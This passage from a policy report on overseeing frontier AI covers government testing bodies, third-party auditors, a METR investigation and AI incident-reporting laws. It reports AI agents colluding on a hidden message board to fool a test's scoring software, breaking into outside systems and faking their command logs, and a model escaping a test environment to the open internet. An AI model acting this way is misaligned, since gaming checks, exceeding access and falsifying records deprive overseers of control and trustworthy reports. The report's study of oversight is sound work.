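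These reasons apply to the benchmark and the messages much more than to the framework, which sets out how companies and the government deal with each other. A tax office can publish the tax code without revealing whom it plans to audit. The government told Protect Democracy that publishing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. These claims are hard to accept for all seven pages of the framework, because the executive order had already made the framework's outline public. No court had ruled on the question when Bot Mutiny described the refusal.

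People who usually disagree about regulation have also objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not know the criteria, the companies, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for public standards that companies and their customers could understand, and suggested putting any sensitive details in a classified annex. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators later asked how much the industry had influenced the framework.

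The annex is a sensible compromise. Without revealing any test questions, the public part could state who decides, how long a test lasts, what a company can do if it disagrees, and how often models have crossed the threshold. That would be enough for an outsider to notice if, for example, one company's models always passed in three days and another's always took 30.

### Britain's institute and the Mythos tests

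The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1 billion. Its leaders come largely from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Their experience gives the institute expertise that few public bodies have, but its staff may also share the companies' assumptions about what is worth testing.

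Like CAISI, the institute has no direct regulatory powers, and a company that disliked its results could refuse it access next time. Companies may be reluctant to do so, because a refusal would attract attention and those that sell a model for cyber defence benefit from a credible outside test. But these reasons would have little effect on a company that wanted to keep a model's existence secret.

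The institute used two kinds of hacking test on Mythos, both of which it had also used on other models. In capture-the-flag exercises, which are common in security training, the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises test one skill at a time, at four levels of difficulty. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute has run such tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with several years of earlier models on the same basis.

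The second kind, a *cyber range*, is a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. This tests whether a model with the separate skills can combine them. For example, a hacker may have to recognise in step 19 that a password found in step 4 opens another machine. The 32-step attack on a company network is called The Last Ones, and the industrial simulation Cooling Tower.

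| Test | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Newer version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag exercises | 73% success | – |
| The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Not finished | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, already got halfway through The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder. Looking only at completed attacks leaves out that progress and might make Mythos's ability seem wholly new.

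The institute also used its tests to estimate how fast AI hacking ability was growing. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and the institute could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. The institute is a well-funded public body with no product to sell, but it had underestimated progress twice in about six months, so officials can misjudge the pace of AI even when no company has misled them.

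The institute's influence comes from its place in government. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and an official from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Critics of the White House's plans for CAISI worry about this kind of closeness. It causes less concern in Britain partly because the institute publishes its findings. When two official letters described its findings on Mythos differently in April, anyone could check them against the institute's own report. Descriptions of a CAISI test of an American model can't be checked this way today.

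### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 and planned a staff of more than 140, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators. The office also enforces the EU's AI Act and supports the European AI industry, so this number is not comparable with the British institute's 100 technical staff. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help it assess dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

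The Commission's main advantage is its legal power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, which neither CAISI nor the British institute has. In April, before it could use this power, the Commission was still in talks with Anthropic about Mythos while British ministers were writing to businesses about their own institute's results. A right of access would have shortened those talks, but the Commission would still have needed a cyber range, years of earlier scores for comparison and people who knew how to get the model to perform at its best.

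The AI Office also has a potential conflict of interest. It belongs to the European Commission, which wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity, just as CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. Some American lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State for this reason, but those departments use AI models or negotiate over them, so they would have conflicts of interest too.

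### What an honest test can miss

A model that fails a task under the conditions testers set might still succeed under others, whereas a success shows that it can do the task. Most errors in honest tests therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

Effort is one of those conditions. The institute let Mythos use up to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write, for each attempt at The Last Ones. Performance was still rising at that limit. A foreign intelligence service could use more tokens, so for the institute's purposes the score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Testers also need skill and time to write good instructions and connect the model to suitable tools, a setup called a harness. A different harness can greatly raise a model's score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, and a government tester with only a week may not find the best one.

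Testers who make only ten attempts can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. Suppose a model from Larch, the hypothetical company, would break into a hospital network in one attempt out of ten on average. All ten attempts would fail about 35 percent of the time, and an honest tester might then report that the model could not do it. A criminal who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed.

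A small number of attempts can also exaggerate a change. The newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones six times, and the older version completed it three times. If the two versions were equally able and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine by chance almost one time in five, so this result alone doesn't justify a claim that performance doubled. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, three times, and that makes luck a less likely explanation.

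Limited access can make test results inaccurate, for example if testers have only the version with safeguards or the company retrains the model after testing. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Officials can also be alarmed by a test result for the wrong reason. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute stressed it had explicitly told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network. The test therefore measured what a hacker could do with the model and did not show that Mythos would attack a network on its own initiative.

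Testers sometimes publish early because a quick answer is more useful than a complete one. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the same month that the Chinese model's developer released it. The assessment covered only hacking, and the AI Security Institute planned to run its full set of comparisons once the developer had published the model's parameters. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That was a useful warning, but testing whether a model will hack on request does not show whether it will stay inside a test environment. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from one in August during tests run by someone else and reached the open internet.

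A 30-day limit makes such gaps more likely, but what the company provides, and when, also matters. Testers could learn a great deal in a month if Larch delivers its final model on the first day, with removable safeguards and an engineer to answer questions. If it delivers an unfinished version and takes three weeks to fix the connection, they will have little more than a week. A testing agreement should begin the testing period when the testers have a working model, and require the company to report any later retraining. Testers should also publish the number of attempts and the computing budget next to each score, so that readers do not mistake a lower bound on the model's abilities for an upper bound.

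### A second assessor

Under the executive order, the NSA helps design the benchmark, and its director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same agency sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. This objection holds even for people who trust the NSA completely, because an honest test can easily be wrong.

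The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings, AI and cybersecurity staff, and Pentagon contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The government already uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing, in which an outside assessor examines a service and federal agencies make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a hospital or water company would have a way to apply.

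This would help most with expertise and with money from developers. It would do less about pressure from the government, because the centres depend on the Pentagon for much of their work. If a centre found an Anthropic model to be safer than the Pentagon had said, it would have to contradict its sponsor during a court case, in a report that only the sponsor and a few other agencies could read.

Congress could reduce that pressure by requiring the centre to send the same report to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which can read classified material. The centre should also run its tests before it sees the NSA's results, because an assessor who knows the expected answer may stop looking once the results match. Both teams would have to work within the same 30 days, so they would need access to the model at the same time.

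## Outside evaluators and auditors

Companies also let *third-party evaluators*, which are organisations outside both the company and government, test their models. Some evaluators now also want to conduct *audits*, which are independent checks of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see.

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical company that sells AI to hospitals, promises never to release a model that can break into hospital networks. An evaluator could test Larch's newest model and find that it fails to break in, but that result would apply only to that model. To learn whether Larch keeps its promise, an auditor would also ask who at Larch approves a release, whether they see the test results first, and whether the model on sale is the one the evaluator tested.

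*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company. Companies keep many versions of their models, and testers may see only the best-behaved ones. A company can change the filters or tools around a model after the test. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but its internal computers badly, so a thief could steal the model and run it without safeguards.

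*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers had run 68 percent of them themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The study could count only disclosed funding.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Suppose the health ministry asks an auditor to check Larch's claim that its safety team approved the latest model before release.

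An auditor with only public documents can look for contradictions, such as a safety report dated after the launch, but cannot find out whether anyone gave the approval. Interviews show how Larch makes decisions in practice. If the head of safety remembers having two days to read the test results and the product manager remembers two weeks, the auditor knows to investigate the discrepancy. But employees can forget, and they may want to protect their employer.

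Internal records are better evidence. The auditor can read the dated approval, compare it with the test logs and repeat some of the tests. At this stage the auditor would probably discover that Larch's model completed 31 break-ins without its safeguards, a result Larch left out of its report to the ministry. The auditor could still miss records that Larch did not hand over. Continuous access reduces that risk, because a log of Larch's chip use could reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned. The log would also show when Larch retrained the model and made the auditor's earlier findings out of date.

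Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into four "AI Assurance Levels". Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
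| 2: moderate | Months; test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years; all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Permanent; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

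An audit based only on public documents would not reach level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

A level 2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, so it would be much more useful to a minister worried about carelessness or selective reporting than to one who suspects the company is lying. The main obstacles to higher-level audits are protecting the company's secrets, finding enough qualified auditors and developing the monitoring technology. Money is a smaller obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is little compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to train a leading model.

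If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. This is the economists' argument that withholding information suggests the information is bad. It works better for an auditor than for a ministry, because an auditor who has seen a test in a staff calendar knows there should be a result.

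An audit also needs a standard to check against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also make no standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor could confirm today that Larch's safety team approved a release, but not that the team was right to think the model safe.

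Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that might carry out such audits, so they stand to benefit from demand for them. Cotra also works for one, which makes these doubts more persuasive.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In late July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study the behaviour of its agents, which had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board the agents had used. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

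The investigators found much that OpenAI's first announcement had not included. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the software scoring their test worked so that they could fool it.

Some agents had also found a way to tamper with the evidence, making their records show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the records contained such fakes. Those METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. Auditors normally trust a computer's logs more than its owner's memory, but with capable AI agents they also need to know whether the agents could have altered the logs.

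OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had added one of them, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover:

- the agents' use of other unauthorised message boards since May
- their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
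- OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

METR published its report on 26 August, nine days before the public learned of the agents' earlier activity on the German wiki. METR did what it had agreed to do, but an official who read only its report would have had good independent evidence about one week in July and little about the months before.

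METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message board, including some records from the first set. METR also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

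The investigators then checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had records of the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The check was not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the records, but OpenAI would have had to remove an agent's traces from both to hide it.

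Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of the same model were among the attackers. METR reports that the model made mistakes, overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The team could not rule out that the model had lied. A model from another company could have reread a sample as a check, but OpenAI would have had to agree to share the records.

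OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could state publicly if it thought OpenAI had removed something important without explanation, and it raised no such objection. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

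That admission makes METR more credible, but the weakness is real, and Britain's AI Security Institute shares it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the company's fixes would work. OpenAI's terms excluded both.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Companies or governments have to deal with the dangers that evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports, from March 2023 to August 2026, contained 1,120 separate findings. The team classified 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular developer's models.

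Casper and colleagues looked for a public response from the company to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. They counted only specific measures, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, that were proportionate to the risk and that the company explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazard findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

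Companies may have acted on some of the 154 dangers without the study recording a response. Suppose a university team discovers a phrase that switches off the safeguards on Larch's model. If Larch fixes the fault the next day without announcing it, or announces the fix but credits its own staff, the study would record no response. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement might help criminals attack customers who still use the old version, or help someone sue the company.

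Companies certainly fix some problems without publicly documenting it. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. If companies had addressed half of the 154 findings that have no documented action, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 percent, instead of the documented 14 percent. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

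The study shows that an official who relies on public information usually cannot tell whether a company has fixed a known fault. The team that found the fault could often check with little effort by trying the same attack on the current model. Governments could also ask the company to say within a set period, such as 90 days, whether it has fixed the problem, disputes the finding or accepts the risk. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responses and follow-up, based on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

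The low number of binding decisions matters for the fifth premise, that errors in official assessments change what governments do. If governments rarely act on correct findings, correcting an assessment may not change their decisions either. But counting only binding decisions leaves out other useful responses to test results, such as the British ministers' nonbinding letter about Mythos.

### Marriages, donors and free computing

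Critics also question whether evaluators are independent enough to be trusted. Curi reported in September that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

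The reply about money does not address a concern about marriage. The reply about timing is more relevant, because it means the investigator's spouse did not hold the position during the investigation. Investigators could address such concerns in advance by listing in the report their close relationships with company staff and directors, including any that begin before publication.

METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, and by a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier companies but accepts large amounts of free computing credits from the companies. It used about $400,000 worth in the OpenAI investigation, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues think a whole level 1 audit might cost. METR could not spend the credits on salaries, so they are a weaker inducement than a fee. They still create dependence, because METR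 could not have analysed the records in the time it had without them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

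Gyges was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, which signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can narrow them later.

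The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for the company being evaluated, once consulted for it or have a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Adding questions to a form could close most of these gaps, but it would not remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back, which Bak-Coleman also mentions.

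An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces how people move between the forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to *effective altruism*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its supporters worry that AI could destroy humanity. Some critics therefore suspect evaluators of protecting companies, while others suspect them of exaggerating the danger. As with companies, officials may not know which way to correct for the bias.

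The field has always been small, as companies and safety officials told Curi, so evaluators have as much trouble finding experts without ties to AI companies as government testing bodies do. Ties alone do not prove that an evaluator changed a finding. Better evidence would come from comparing how evaluators with and without ties to a company assess the same model using the same tests.

Evaluators also disagree about how their work should be funded. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in established industries. Donations can run out, and donors may have their own opinions about AI, but evaluators who are paid for their work have a reason to please whoever pays them.

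### When the client pays the auditor

A field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much that reason matters. From 1996, highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The firm took pollution readings on three visits. The rules looked strict, since an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could serve the same plant for only three years in a row.

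*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system barely worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently reported some readings they had not taken.

Together with the state regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things over two years:

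1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

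The third change made regular cheating risky. If each false report had a 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who filed ten would have only about an 11 percent chance of escaping every check.

At the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants in the control group. The table compares their readings for particles in chimney smoke with those the auditors reported.

| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
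|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Auditors under the old system apparently invented numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent.

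Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is encouraging for AI, which has few evaluators. However, random assignment and central pay would do less to limit the influence of friendships.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits worked here partly because the regulator was known to act on bad results, sometimes by cutting off a plant's electricity.

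Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution has agreed units and a legal limit, and a second team can measure it again within days. Engineers could repeat Larch's hospital break-in tests if Larch saved the exact version of the model the first team tested. But they could not yet check a rating of how likely the model is to escape human control, because two competent teams might honestly disagree.

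### When the manufacturer's staff do the inspecting

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. Boeing employees, for example, did much of the work of showing that the 737 MAX met the safety rules. The FAA relies on manufacturers because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Governments rely on AI companies for much the same reasons.

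The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave the software considerably more power to move the tail, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated the software on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

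In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. But the assessment could have gone wrong even if every Boeing employee had been honest, because it was partly based on an earlier version of the aircraft. An AI evaluator has the same problem if Larch retrains its model after the test.

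The FAA had more power over Boeing than any American agency has over an AI company, since an airliner cannot carry passengers without FAA approval. But the FAA could not use that power to act on a fact it had not learned. The 737 MAX shows that a regulator needs to hear about every important change and to keep enough experts of its own to understand what the change means. It does not prove that delegation always fails, since flying became much safer during decades of delegation.

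### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a system that resembles the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards. AI companies that chose to join would pay into a fund that would pay auditors and help new auditing firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so Larch could no longer pick a lenient firm or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

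Garcia and Siegel Singh favor private auditors because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse that assigned the auditors would also be a federal body, and the White House could put the same pressure on it as it has put on CAISI. A public lottery among the accredited firms would make it harder for officials to steer a case to a friendly auditor, although they could still influence which firms got accreditation.

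Companies with the most to hide might stay out, because joining would be voluntary. Customers could treat a refusal to join as a bad sign, and governments could buy only from companies that had joined. Brundage and colleagues also recommend making audits a condition of government purchases. However, a government that badly needs a particular model may make an exception, as the NSA did when it kept using Anthropic's Mythos after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

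Voluntary fees would also give large companies influence over the clearinghouse. Suppose it has five members, each audit costs $2 million, and the fees, which rise with revenue, bring in $10 million. If Larch pays $4 million of that and leaves, the clearinghouse has $6 million for four audits that cost $8 million. Its director may therefore hesitate to approve a tough audit of Larch. Requiring companies to pay several years in advance would reduce this pressure, and compulsory fees would largely remove it.

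There may also be too few auditors for random assignment to make much difference. If the clearinghouse accredits eight firms and five have recent ties to Larch, only three can take the job. Larch could guess which firms it might get and offer their staff jobs before the draw. A one- or two-year ban on auditors joining companies they have audited would help, but would also make auditing less attractive to people whom AI companies want to hire.

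The clearinghouse would need surprise checks as well as random assignment, as in Gujarat, because an auditor on a fixed fee can save money by doing less work. It would also need to give its auditors a right to see records. METR got its most useful data because OpenAI agreed to its request for more. Larch might refuse such a request from an auditor it had not chosen, and the auditor could then do little except report the refusal.

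## Legal duties to report, inspection and whistleblowing

A legislature can make it illegal for a company to refuse to show its records, while an auditor can only report the refusal. California has required frontier AI companies to report some risks since January 2026. The European Union has been able to fine these companies and inspect their models since 2 August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report after a model breaks out of a test.

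### Promises and duties

Companies can make voluntary commitments faster than legislatures can pass laws. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for public incident reports needed no legislation, and outsiders could learn more from such reports than from the confidential ones that state laws require. The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. The federal testing process under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary.

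A company that breaks such a promise pays no fine, and it can withdraw or narrow the promise just when an honest report would embarrass it most.

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in the summer, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

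The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

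### What the three laws require

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act is much broader. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills in its details for the most advanced models.

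| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 calculations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| How soon after an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days |
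| Internal models | A summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | The same | Disputed |
| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 | No trade secrets |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Right to inspect models | No | No | Yes |

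Both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term includes death or injury caused by a stolen model or a model that is out of control. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

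Whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported depends on this wording. As far as public accounts show, nobody was killed or injured. But some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their commands during a test of hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that this was a reportable incident. Another lawyer could answer that the falsified records METR found were small experiments that did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's code fits the attack much better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a company's model, which the company must report within five days.

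Both states also forbid companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban covers an invented test result and probably some omissions. It would be harder to use against a company that chose an easy test, because the company could say it thought the test was reasonable.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million in California. If the company thought California would discover one in ten hidden incidents, the expected fine for hiding one would be at most $100,000. According to the economic theory of silence, a penalty that small does little to make companies report. Companies may still comply to protect their reputations and government contracts. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but neither state sets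 a fine for those that fail to.

Another gap is that SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore override the developer's duty to tell California about an incident.

### A dangerous ability that only the company knows about

Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical hospital AI company, has grown to $2 billion in revenue, does research in California and New York, and sells other models in Europe. On 1 March 2027 its staff find that a new model, which only they use, can break into a hospital's network and shut down equipment without human help. Larch last sent the two states a summary of its internal risks on 28 February. Two attacks follow the discovery, and Larch notices them the same day. The table shows what the authorities would learn if Larch disclosed only what the law requires.

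| Event | California | New York | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: Larch discovers the ability | A summary at the end of May | A summary at the end of May | Nothing about the ability, unless it asks |
| 10 March: the model breaks into a real hospital, but nobody is hurt | Probably nothing before the summary | Probably nothing before the summary | A report by 15 March, if the AI Act covers the model and Larch has signed the code |
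| 20 March: a second break-in kills a patient | A report by 4 April | A report by 23 March | A report by 25 March, on the same conditions |

None of the three laws sets a quick deadline for reporting a dangerous ability, because their short deadlines apply only after an incident. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both states would hear about the discovery only at the end of May.

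The summary might not alarm anyone either. The states require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Larch could honestly conclude that this risk was low because only trusted employees had access. The summary could leave out how many hospitals the model had broken into. Kwon and Casper note that the state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test data, and give officials no way to verify them independently. They also note that neither law defines "extensive" internal use or says which changes to a model require an updated report between summaries.

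Because summaries are due only every three months, a model could go from first internal use to public launch before one is required. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. It is unclear whether California received a summary that covered Mythos. Cal OES's public warning in April relied on second-hand information, but that does not show the office lacked a summary, since it could not have published a confidential one.

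Lawmakers could close much of this gap with little extra paperwork. Both states already require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A legislature could also require developers to report within 72 hours when a model crosses one. New York might not need a new law, because RAISE lets its new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Companies might respond by setting higher thresholds or testing less, so the office would also need to specify some of the tests.

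The duty to send summaries applies only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products would not have to send the states a summary, even though all its models would be internal.

### What the EU can inspect

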